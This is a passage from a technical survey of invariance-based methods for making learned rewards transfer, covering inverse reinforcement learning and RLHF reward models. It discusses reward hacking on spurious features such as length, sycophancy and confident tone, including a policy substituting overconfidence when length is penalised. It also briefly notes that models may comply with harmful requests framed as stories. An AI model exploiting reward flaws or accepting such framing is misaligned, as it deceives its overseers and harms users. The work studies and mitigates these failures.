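The pooled experts keep the margin 75% of the time, so maximum-entropy IRL gives it a reward of ln 3, or about 1.10. The penalty treats the disagreement between the groups as a sign that the margin is spurious. With the objective from the three-route example, which weights the groups equally, the margin's reward falls to about 0.82 at λ = 1 and 0.14 at λ = 10, and approaches zero as λ grows.

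Now suppose someone blocks part of the safer route, and the detour lowers the reward by 0.5 units. A policy trained on the unpenalised reward still keeps the margin, because 1.10 is more than 0.5. A policy trained on the λ = 10 reward walks along the edge, and may fall if the floor has also been waxed.

Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all the experts perform the same task optimally. The less careful group arguably breaks this assumption, but this can't be seen in the recordings because nobody fell. A harmless preference for walking near a window could produce the same percentages, and the penalty would reduce the reward for it by exactly the same amount.

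### Different experts on the same floor

Invariance across experts can fail to remove a spurious feature if the experts all act under the same dynamics. If every expert works on a dry floor, running may correlate with good performance in every group because it saves time. A reward for running would then look invariant, even though running on a waxed floor leads to falls. Different experts in one environment also cannot resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping.

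Kamath and colleagues prove that a relation can hold across infinitely many training settings and still fail in a wider family of settings, if the training settings all come from one part of the family's range. If the family varies smoothly enough, in a precise mathematical sense, and the variables take finitely many values, almost any two settings are enough to identify every relation that exact IRM would accept across the family. Small changes in friction might be this smooth, but adding a wall or disabling a leg probably would not be.

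### Possible remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations in more varied settings, including ones with different dynamics. This requires more demonstrations, and the learner must compute the model's average separately for each set of dynamics. A wider range of experts is also less likely to share one goal.

Yoshida and Slavakis try to get more variety from the existing data by giving some training settings negative weight in the penalty, which lets their method extrapolate beyond those settings. It beat other IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets. To make the extrapolation possible, they square each example's slope before averaging, rather than after. In the regression example, the correct rule, which predicts Y from X₁, then has penalties of 4 and 64 instead of zero, while always predicting 0 still has no penalty. A strong penalty could therefore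 favour always predicting 0 over the correct rule.

Another option is to infer the settings. Lopez-Paz mentions one method for doing this, XRM. Wang and colleagues describe another, ZIN, which searches for the division of the data that makes the penalty largest while the predictor trains to reduce it. For rewards, ZIN's search could easily separate careful experts from careless ones and so remove the safety margin. The search also can't create variation that the data lack.

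Wang and colleagues' method learns the penalty's strength during training, so nobody has to choose λ by hand. It outperformed the version it extends in most of their experiments. But it learns the strength by making the penalty as large as possible, and a stronger penalty isn't always better, as the safety margin shows.

Information-bottleneck versions of IRM limit how much information the features can carry, to try to remove the spurious ones. Grunenwald and colleagues cite this work as giving guarantees for classification under more specific assumptions. But a spurious feature can be more compact than the invariant one. If the bottleneck allowed only one feature in the example with A and B, it would keep the sum A + B, because the sum predicts the label better than the invariant feature does.

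Exact IRM fixes the mistake with shape and colour by letting w be any function instead of a single multiplier. Adding linear weights is not enough, since Kamath and colleagues prove that this allows exactly the same predictors as a single multiplier. A nonlinear w brings back the computationally demanding inner optimisation problem in every setting, and it can fit noise when there are few demonstrations. Even exact IRM can select the wrong one of two invariant features if the one that performs better in training performs worse elsewhere.

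The easiest fix is to lower λ, which requires less invariance. At λ = 1, the safety margin keeps about three quarters of its reward, but a harmless habit with the same percentages would keep the same share.

### What to check before using the penalty

- The recordings identify each demonstration's setting, and nobody divided them by something that the outcome affects.
- The suspected feature's relation to good behaviour differs between settings. Fitting a separate reward to each group gives a rough check.
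- There are more settings than plausible spurious features, and their habits don't cancel.
- The experts share one goal, and someone who knows the task has confirmed that their differences don't involve safety or other parts of it.
- The settings include the kind of change in dynamics that the new policy will face.
- Each setting has enough demonstrations for real differences to stand out from chance. The penalty should fall clearly when the setting labels are shuffled.
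- There is a way to choose λ without the true reward, such as a small set of trusted comparisons from the new environment.

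## What other methods make learned rewards transfer?

Apart from labels that give each demonstration's setting, the invariance penalty uses the same data as ordinary IRL. Most rival methods need more than that, and they address different failures:

| Approach | Extra information it needs | Failure it addresses | Comparison with the invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where the expert demonstrates | Control over the expert's environment | Potential shaping | None |
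| Asking for reasons | A reason for at least some comparisons | Spurious features | None |
| Transition-aware shaping | A learned model of the dynamics | Noisy outcomes during training | None |
| Separate codes for dynamics and goal | Labels for both, and some expert states from the new environment | Rewards tied to particular combinations of the two | None |
| Invariant policies | Usually setting labels | Spurious features in a policy | With IRMv1 on policies, not rewards |
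| Robust IRL | A rough idea of how much the dynamics differ | Expert and learner acting under different dynamics | None |

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Demonstrations under a second set of dynamics can distinguish between rewards that explain the first demonstrations equally well. If the environment is easy to rearrange, the learner can choose the dynamics for each new demonstration.

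Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, request demonstrations in the environment where the learner's uncertainty about the reward would cause the largest loss. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the smallest average loss compared with an agent that knows the reward. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this smallest loss is largest.

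In the left-or-right example with γ = 0.9, suppose the learner gives equal probability to the true reward (1 for being at A) and the shaped one (0.9 for going left). In the original environment, going left is best under both, so the loss is 0. After the swap, going right is best under the true reward, but going left is still best under the shaped one, so every policy loses 0.45 on average. The learner therefore requests its next demonstration in the swapped environment.

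Kleine Buening and colleagues also show a maze with three goals, where the expert always walks to the nearest one. The learner finds out nothing about the other two goals, however often the expert repeats this. Moving the walls makes a different goal the nearest.

Villin and colleagues choose by information gain instead, which lets them prove how quickly the loss falls. The gain from dynamics P is

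g(P) = max over v of (vᵀH_P v) / (vᵀH v),

where v is a direction in which the reward could change, H_P is the information that one round under P provides, and H is the information collected so far. The gain is large if behaviour under P depends strongly on some part of the reward that earlier demonstrations say little about. After 99 demonstrations in the original left-or-right environment and one in the swapped environment, the gain is 1/99 for the original and 1 for the swapped one.

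Calculating H_P requires the true reward, which the learner has to estimate. The method therefore starts with a warm-up in which it uses each available set of dynamics in turn, and then switches to the one with the largest estimated gain. This gives the method its 1/n rate for transfer across the available dynamics. The number of sets affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate.

However much data the learner collects, the learned reward can still be wrong under other dynamics, because parts of the reward may affect behaviour there but not under any of the available dynamics. Only adding different dynamics to the set can fix this error.

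In one experiment, Villin and colleagues used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method collected 100 demonstrations from a set of ten dynamics, except that IRL and behavioural cloning with fixed dynamics used only one of the ten. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
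| Warm-up, then information gain | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Taking turns | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL with one fixed set of dynamics | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning with one fixed set | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the evenly diverse set, any two of the ten dynamics differ by a similar amount. Using all ten matters far more than choosing among them cleverly, and taking turns works almost as well as the best method. In the unevenly diverse set, taking turns barely beats cloning, and choosing by information gain cuts the loss by about a third compared with taking turns. The warm-up slightly worsened the results, although the proof requires it. Villin and colleagues gave it a third of the demonstrations, which was probably too many.

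The advantage was larger with 100 random mazes. With 20 demonstrations, choosing mazes by information gain from the start did as well as taking turns did with 100. It often selected mazes whose walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert has nothing to gain in such a maze and wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward. The environment-design rule tends to avoid these mazes because no policy there is much better than another. A human expert might stop walking instead, so the usefulness of blocked mazes depends on how well the model of the expert matches the real one.

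These experiments used small environments and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The method also assumes that the expert has no irrelevant habits. An expert who likes walking by the river would do it under many dynamics, and the learned reward would probably include the river. Villin and colleagues allow for imperfect experts only by adding an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that designing an environment can include moving objects, which could separate a spurious feature from a relevant one if someone thinks to move the right object.

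### Asking for reasons

People can usually say why they prefer one trajectory to another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* introduces ReCouPLe, a method that uses these reasons to keep spurious features out of the reward.

A language model, which stays fixed, converts the description of the task and the stated reason into lists of numbers, θ and ψ. A trainable network converts each trajectory into another list, φ, and the trajectory's reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

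φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward then splits into φ∥·θ and φ⊥·θ. Training fits the Bradley–Terry model to the person's choices using only the first part. The stricter of two versions also penalizes differences in the second part between the two trajectories. The looser version only encourages the first part to differ more than the second. Both versions include a term that stops the first part from taking over the whole reward.

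For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the preferred trajectory has φ = (2, 1) and the other has φ = (1, 3). Their total rewards are 2.2 and 2.6, which is the wrong order. Ordinary training could correct this by changing either number in φ. ReCouPLe compares only the parts of the rewards that match the reason, 1.6 and 0.8, which are already in the right order. The strict version also brings the remainders, 0.6 and 1.8, closer together.

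The main experiment has a simulated robot arm handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube is always red when the task is to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the task is to place it or push it. The stated reason is always that the cube is larger. The test swaps the colours. These are the average accuracies on the swapped comparisons, where guessing would score 50%:

| Method | Two tasks, numerical input | Four tasks, numerical input | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
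|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |

With four tasks and numerical input, ReCouPLe is hardly better than using comparisons alone. Its advantage is much larger with images, where colour is an easy cue. With two tasks and images, the reward learned from comparisons alone got only 16.7% of the picking comparisons right, so it depended mostly on colour.

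The network can't learn from the reason alone which part of the image shows size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could encode redness in the direction of ψ and satisfy every part of the training loss. But the correlation between colour and preference reverses between tasks, while the reason stays the same. The tasks therefore work much like settings in invariant risk minimisation, which makes an invariance penalty across tasks an obvious baseline. The paper compares ReCouPLe only with methods that don't use the reasons or that use them as an extra training target.

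ReCouPLe did almost as well when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. With two tasks and numerical input, its accuracy on picking was 78.3%, compared with 82.0% when every comparison had a reason and 60.0% when none did. Doubling the number of comparisons raised ReCouPLe's accuracy to 91.3% but hardly helped the other methods, as we would expect if their errors came from the spurious correlation rather than a shortage of data.

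A program generated all the reasons in these experiments. People may give incomplete reasons, or reasons that didn't decide their choice, and ReCouPLe would then train the reward on the wrong feature. The cube test changes colours and keeps the dynamics the same, so it shows that ReCouPLe can reduce reliance on a spurious feature, but not that the reward transfers to new dynamics.

### Building structure into the reward

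AIRL's correction term, γh(s′) − h(s), uses the state that happened to follow each action. When outcomes are random, the correction is noisy. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, learn a model of the dynamics and use the average over possible next states instead:

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

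Suppose an action taken in a state where h is 0 leads half the time to a state where h is 10, and otherwise to one where h is 0. With γ = 0.9, AIRL's correction is 9 or 0, depending on the next state, while the new correction is always 4.5.

Zhan and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with random noise added at each step. With ten expert trajectories, their method scored 2,509 on Walker2d, against 1,171 for AIRL and 1,263 for GAIL, even though AIRL and GAIL trained for ten times as many steps. With 1,000 trajectories, a version of GAIL that reuses stored experience did about as well as their method (3,531 against 3,498). Without noise, that version of GAIL scored much higher on HalfCheetah (10,102 against 6,510).

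The reward is only partly responsible for these gains, because the learned model also generates artificial experience for training the policy. The experiments also don't test reward transfer, since the policies trained and acted in the same noisy environment.

Using this reward under new dynamics would require a model of those dynamics, because the old model could leave the shaping bonus on the wrong action, as in the left-or-right example. Even with a new model, R could contain such a bonus, because R depends on the action.

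ConTraIRL, by Gui and colleagues, is designed for new combinations of familiar parts. In its HalfCheetah data, for example, the robot runs forward on only its front leg and walks forward on only its back leg, but it never walks forward on its front leg. A reward learned from the observed pairs can come to depend on the pairing, much as the robot policies in Xing and colleagues' experiment came to associate an instruction with a camera viewpoint.

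ConTraIRL trains two networks, one for dynamics and one for goals. The dynamics network learns to give similar codes to expert states that share dynamics and stage of the movement but have different goals. The goal network does the same for states that share a goal and stage but have different dynamics. For a new combination of dynamics and goal, the reward for a state is its similarity to the average expert code for those dynamics plus its similarity to the average expert code for that goal, both at the same stage.

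On four simulated robots, ConTraIRL achieved 93% to 97% of the expert's score in new combinations of goals and dynamics. Merging its two networks into one reduced this from 95% to 59% on HalfCheetah and from 93% to 27% on Ant. When only the dynamics varied, ConTraIRL did no better than an earlier method with a single code (both scored 97% on HalfCheetah), so the separation helps only when goals vary too.

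However, ConTraIRL needs a lot of extra information. Every state has a label for its dynamics, its goal and one of 20 stages, which hand-written rules assign from quantities such as speed and elapsed time. The learner also sees 20% of the states from an expert's run in the new combination. With only 10%, the HalfCheetah score fell to 53%, and with none it fell to 4%. Gui and colleagues say that transfer without any such states is outside the scope of their work. The policy for the new combination also trains alongside the reward, so the scores don't show whether the finished reward could train a new policy from scratch.

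### Making the policy invariant or robust

Some methods apply similar ideas to the policy. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar) presents ICIL, which learns a policy using only recordings of an expert. ICIL encodes each observation in two parts, one shared by all settings and one specific to its setting. It trains the shared part so that a classifier can't tell which setting an observation came from. It also trains the two parts to carry as little information about each other as possible, and to predict the next observation together. The policy takes only the shared part as input. Another term in the loss discourages actions that lead to states unlike those the expert visited.

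Bica and colleagues ran the closest available test of the invariance penalty against a rival method. They added the penalty, IRMv1, to four existing imitation methods and compared them with ICIL. One comparison used intensive-care records, where the policy had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. They added spurious variables that matched the doctors' decision 10% of the time in one training setting, 20% in the other and 80% in the test setting.

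IRMv1 changed the four methods' accuracy by −2.8 to +0.8 percentage points, leaving them at 76.6% to 79.1%, while ICIL scored 85.5%. In four game and control tasks, IRMv1 generally didn't help either, and it made training less stable.

This is evidence against simply adding IRMv1 to an imitation loss, but it is weaker evidence about rewards. Behavioural cloning without the penalty scored 78.3% even though the spurious correlation had reversed, so it can't have relied very heavily on the added variables, and there was little reliance for the penalty to remove.

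ICIL hides the setting from a classifier, which means matching feature distributions across settings. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that this can discard a real cause. ICIL also assumes that the dynamics of the task-relevant features stay the same, so a new wall could make its policy fail as easily as it could make a policy learned by behavioral cloning fail.

In *Invariant Representation Learning for Generalizable Imitation*, Jabri, Papadakis and colleagues learn invariant features without labels for the setting each demonstration came from. They alter the irrelevant part of each observation to change the supposedly invariant features as much as possible, then train those features to stay the same. When they apply this to GAIL, both the policy and the discriminator use only these features, so the discriminator's reward should also ignore spurious ones. In tests with planted spurious features,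 their policies did better in unseen environments than policies from rival methods that were given the labels. But they tested only policies trained alongside the discriminator, and did not train a new policy on the finished reward.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner whose dynamics already differ from the expert's during training. Ordinary maximum-causal-entropy IRL trains the learner to visit each state as often as the expert did, including states the expert reached only by accident.

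Suppose an expert on a slippery floor always chooses the right move but reaches the good state, worth 1 per step, only 80% of the time. In the other 20% of runs, it slips into a bad state, worth −1 per step, and can't leave. The learner's floor is dry, so the right move always works. But ordinary IRL makes the learner match how often the expert visits each state, so it chooses the wrong move 20% of the time. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 5.4 instead of 9.

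The robust method adds an opponent that takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. If that probability is 20%, the learner can match how often the expert visits each state only by choosing the right move whenever it is in control. When the opponent is removed after training, the learner always reaches the good state.

In grid experiments, the robust method did better than ordinary IRL when the mismatch was large, and sometimes slightly worse when it was small. Viano and colleagues tried four opponent strengths and plotted the best one in their main results. Choosing the strength requires an estimate of how much the expert's dynamics differ from the learner's. If the opponent is too weak, performance declines as the mismatch grows, much as with ordinary IRL, while an opponent that is too strong makes the policy too cautious.

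## Does invariance help the reward models used to train language models?

Methods based on invariance make these reward models less sensitive to features such as length, and in several experiments the language models trained with them also gave better answers. But most of the methods need a person to name the irrelevant feature or another model to identify what matters, and suppressing one bias can strengthen another. None of these methods uses the IRMv1 penalty.

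### From trajectories to answers

A language model is a policy that picks an answer y to a prompt x. Once developers have fitted a reward model r(x, y) to people's comparisons of answers, they train the policy π to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting policy π_ref, and β sets the cost of moving.

In this setup each answer is a single step, so there are no dynamics to change. The data still shift, because users send new prompts and training moves the policy towards answers unlike those people compared. The usual spurious features are an answer's length, its agreement with the user (called sycophancy when it comes at the expense of the truth), and its style, such as formatting or a confident tone. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reverses reward models' rankings just by adding a warning to the better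 answer and a reassuring phrase to the worse one.

### Counterfactual invariance

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a reward that meets a condition called counterfactual invariance. Let Z be an irrelevant attribute, and let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had been z. The reward is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

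If Z is length, an answer's score must stay the same when only its length changes. IRM compares groups of data, but checking this condition requires comparing two versions of the same answer, and usually only one has been written.

We can learn what people value from comparisons only under certain conditions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, take two of them from causal inference. Unconfoundedness means that nothing unrecorded influences both which answers people see and which they prefer. Latent positivity means that every combination of the underlying features has some chance of appearing. Positivity fails if every accurate answer in the data is long and every inaccurate one is short, just as it failed on the floor where every muddy square was brown. No amount of such data can separate accuracy from length.

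### Matching scores across lengths

Wang and colleagues don't try to write the missing versions. They use a consequence of invariance instead: under their causal assumptions, an invariant score has the same distribution at every length. They sort answers into bins by length and minimise

−average log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′).

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The second term sums the distance between the score distributions P_m and P_m′ over every pair of bins. This distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, across all functions in a chosen class.

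Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal score distributions don't guarantee invariance. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half are chat, and half the answers to each kind are long. A reward model gives +1 to long code answers and short chat answers, and −1 to the rest. Long and short answers have identical distributions of scores, so the penalty is zero. Yet switching an answer between long and short always changes its score by 2.

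The penalty can also count against a correct reward. Suppose 80% of long answers are accurate but only 40% of short ones are, because careful writers tend to write more. A reward of 1 for accurate answers and 0 for inaccurate ones isn't computed from length, but it averages 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones. The paper's causal graph rules this case out by assuming that anything that length doesn't affect is also independent of length.

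A conditional version of the penalty compares preferred answers only with preferred answers and rejected ones only with rejected ones. In the accuracy example, it would not penalize the correct reward if people always preferred accurate answers to inaccurate ones.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions by training language models on the resulting rewards. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the others, they filtered review datasets so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table shows how often all 50 sampled answers to a prompt contained the agreeing phrase, and the average accuracy at classifying reviews that mention the concept:

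| Reward model | Always agrees | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% | 97.7% | 88.0% | 65.3% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% | 98.6% | 57.6% | 82.4% |

The gains on Yelp are large, but neither version is reliable across the three datasets. On IMDB, the conditional penalty reduced the measured bias but also cost much of the accuracy, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason for future work. The agreement test is narrow because the user in its template always suggests the correct answer. It shows that the penalty can remove a verbal habit, but not that it stops a model from agreeing with false claims.

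On length, they report that both versions beat a reward model with a simple length penalty, and that a model trained with a stronger invariance penalty ranks shorter answers higher.

### Editing the answers

Text is easy to rewrite, so another approach is to create approximate counterfactuals. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Crome, which doesn't require a list of spurious features. A language model lists attributes that should matter, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

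Crome also takes two answers and puts them under an unrelated question, with the label "tie". A long answer and a short answer about tides are equally useless to someone asking about tax, so length shouldn't separate them. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2. These ties leave a loophole, since a network could learn to ignore length only when both answers are off-topic.

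Crome raised the average accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from 79.1% to 85.5% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 83.5%. Crome's lead over RRM came mostly from safety questions (84.1% against RRM's 73.1%), and it scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

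Srivastava and colleagues then altered the test questions with paraphrases, irrelevant text and other changes that keep the meaning. The best version of Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still dropped by 19.8% relative to the unaltered questions, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to these changes remained.

Crome also beat an ordinary reward model in best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. A larger N gives the reward model more chances to overrate a poor answer and pick it. With N = 4, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 28.1% of cases and the ordinary model's in 13.9%. With N = 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome's advantage stayed at about two to one as N grew.

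Crome's theory assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes a spurious one. Real rewrites break this assumption, because a clearer explanation is often longer. The method also relies on the oracle to identify which attributes are relevant. The conference abstract of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes the attributes as ones that are causally relevant "or the oracle deems to be". Replacing the oracle with a weaker model reduced the gains but didn't eliminate them.

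Related methods are narrower. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers that separate content quality from wordiness. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) rewards relevance, measured by how well an answer predicts its prompt, instead of targeting spurious features. This raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% with a nine-billion-parameter model.

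### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate relevant from irrelevant information inside the network. Their method, CausalRM, turns the network's representation of a prompt and answer into a causal part, c, and a non-causal part, n. Only c feeds into the reward. The training objective is to minimise

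L_pref + λ₁KL_c + λ₂L_rec + λ₃KL_n − λ₄L_adv.

L_pref is the usual comparison loss. The KL terms limit how much information each part holds, and L_rec is the error in rebuilding the original representation from both parts together. L_adv is the loss of an adversary that predicts people's preferences from n. The adversary trains to lower this loss while the rest of the network trains to raise it, which strips n of anything that predicts preferences.

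But spurious features also predict preferences. In one test, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If they added it to each answer independently, then when only one answer has the phrase, that answer is the preferred one 94% of the time. The adversary should therefore remove the phrase from n, and the rebuilding term should push it into c, where it can affect the reward. Only the limit on c's information counteracts this, and it doesn't distinguish spurious features from relevant ones either.

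CausalRM nevertheless did well on this test. When the phrase appeared in 30% of each kind of answer, CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than when it was trained and tested on unaltered data, while an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points. Its scores also hardly varied with the length of mathematical solutions. But the objective doesn't explain these results, and the data contain no separate settings that could show which features are unstable.

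The experiments on mathematics also measured the trained policies, using the correctness of their final answers as the true reward:

| Reward model | Reward accuracy, familiar tests | Policy accuracy, familiar tests | Reward accuracy, new tests | Policy accuracy, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
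| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

InfoRM, which limits information without splitting it, ranked answers almost as accurately as the ordinary reward model but produced far worse policies. As in the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues, accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how well the trained policy would perform. CausalRM's advantage over GoalRM is small. Yang and colleagues cite the invariance penalty of Ovinnikov and colleagues as related work but don't include it in these experiments.

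### Guarantees, and what they assume about people

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, give a condition under which the relevant information can be recovered. They assume that hidden variables generate the text. Some of these variables depend on a recorded spurious attribute, such as length, and the rest, which hold the relevant information, are independent of it. If the probability of every event involving the first group changes with the attribute, unlimited data are enough to recover the second group, up to a reversible change of coordinates.

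This guarantee is only as good as its definition of "spurious". If careful writers produce answers that are both longer and more accurate, accuracy isn't independent of length, and the method may discard accuracy.

Their method, CARD, learns the hidden variables first and then trains a reward on the independent ones. They compared it with the penalty of Wang and colleagues on similar artificial biases, varying how strongly the spurious feature agreed with the correct answer in the test. These are the worst accuracies across the variations:

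| Reward model | Agreeing phrase | Product concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Distribution-matching penalty | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The penalty barely helped with the product concept and did worse than random scores. The reward models in this test were small networks on top of BERT, an older language model, so the result doesn't overturn the gains Wang and colleagues found with an eight-billion-parameter model. CARD's accuracy is also low in absolute terms.

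Ng and colleagues prove a second result, which uses differences between people and applies when nobody has recorded the spurious attribute. If one person's judgements depend on hidden variables 1 to 4 and another's on variables 3 to 5, the method keeps the shared variables, 3 and 4. The data determine the shared variables under further assumptions, including that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the variables. They didn't test this version on text.

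The variables the judges share are the right ones only if every judge uses every relevant variable and no spurious variable influences all of them. Length stays in the reward if all the judges like long answers, and safety drops out if only some of them check whether medical advice is safe. The same problem arose with the careful and careless experts near the staircase.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a user's objective can also confound an ordinary reward model. For example, people who test a chatbot for harmful behaviour write different prompts from people who want help with homework, and they judge answers differently. A reward model trained on data from both groups can attribute differences in judgement to the prompt's wording when they come from the users' objectives. To avoid this, the model needs information about each user's objective.

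### When some contexts give more reliable rewards

A model may refuse a plainly worded harmful request but comply when the same request is part of a story. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat the different wordings as settings and train the policy, rather than the reward model, to behave consistently across them. A program can check the answers to some versions, such as multiple-choice questions, but the reward for open-ended versions comes from a less reliable automated judge.

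The V-REx penalty on the variance of the losses is a natural choice, but the policy can also reduce the variance by getting worse where it was good. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on open-ended ones, and the objective is the average loss plus β times the variance. The derivative of the objective with respect to the lower loss is 0.5 − 0.2β. When β exceeds 2.5, this is negative, so making the multiple-choice answers slightly worse improves the objective.

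Their alternative, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), uses the penalty

Σ (loss in context c − loss in the checkable context)²,

summed over the open-ended contexts, and treats the checkable loss as a fixed number when computing the gradient. The penalty can then reduce the gap only by changing open-ended behaviour. If the open-ended reward is suspiciously high, the penalty also pushes it down. Across safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, AIR improved accuracy on groups of related prompts by 12.71% and consistency on unfamiliar data by 33.49%.

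AIR depends on the two rewards having comparable scales. If open-ended questions are easier, or the judge scores more generously, the penalty will discourage good answers. AIR is still a useful correction to methods that treat every setting as equally trustworthy.

### Reward bias substitution

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise the most serious objection to removing biases one at a time. Spurious features are often correlated, so when a correction reduces the reward for one, the language model may learn to exploit another during training.

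They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), with four training runs for each λ:

| Measure | No length penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
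| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the drop in trivia accuracy. A shift towards confidence may not fully explain that drop, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and forcing answers to be shorter might reduce accuracy directly. A fixed penalty per token also isn't an invariance method, because it can make short answers score higher instead of removing the effect of length.

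Substitution can happen even when the correction is exact. Suppose answers are plain, padded or overconfident, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and learned rewards of 0, 2 and 1. A correction lowers the learned reward for padding from 2 to 0. With the KL term and β = 1, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1.

| Starting policy | True reward before correction | True reward after correction | Overconfident answers before | Overconfident answers after |
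|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half plain, half padded | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0% | 0% |
| One third of each | 0.42 | 0.32 | 24% | 58% |

The same correction helps one policy and harms the other. Any test that scores the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases, because the reward model and the answers are the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true reward of every test answer is known. Their theorem establishes that such cases exist but doesn't estimate how common they are.

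They also re-tested a published method that subtracts the estimated effect of length. When they pooled answers to all the prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative for four of the models, and for three of those it was stronger than before. This resembles the code-and-chat example, where opposite biases cancelled out in the pooled data. A second published method improved the true reward for four of the five models, so such corrections can still help.

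Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring both the true reward and other suspected features, including confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to rule out substitution, although 12 report that the true reward improved without showing a fall elsewhere.

The experiments with Crome and CausalRM partly answer the objection. Neither method targets a single named feature, and both improved the answers that a policy produced or a reward model selected. That is evidence of a net benefit, which matters more than whether some harmless feature also changed. The methods could still have introduced a new bias that the judge or the mathematics tests can't detect, and even the recommended checks cover only the features that someone measures.

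### What carries over to demonstrations

Substitution applies directly to rewards learned from demonstrations. On the floor where every muddy square was brown, the learned reward deducted 1.1 for mud and 1.1 for brown. If a penalty forces the weight on brown to zero, ordinary fitting moves the whole deduction of 2.2 to mud, as intended. If someone wrongly treats mud as the spurious feature, the deduction moves to brown instead, and no one could detect the mistake from the demonstrations.

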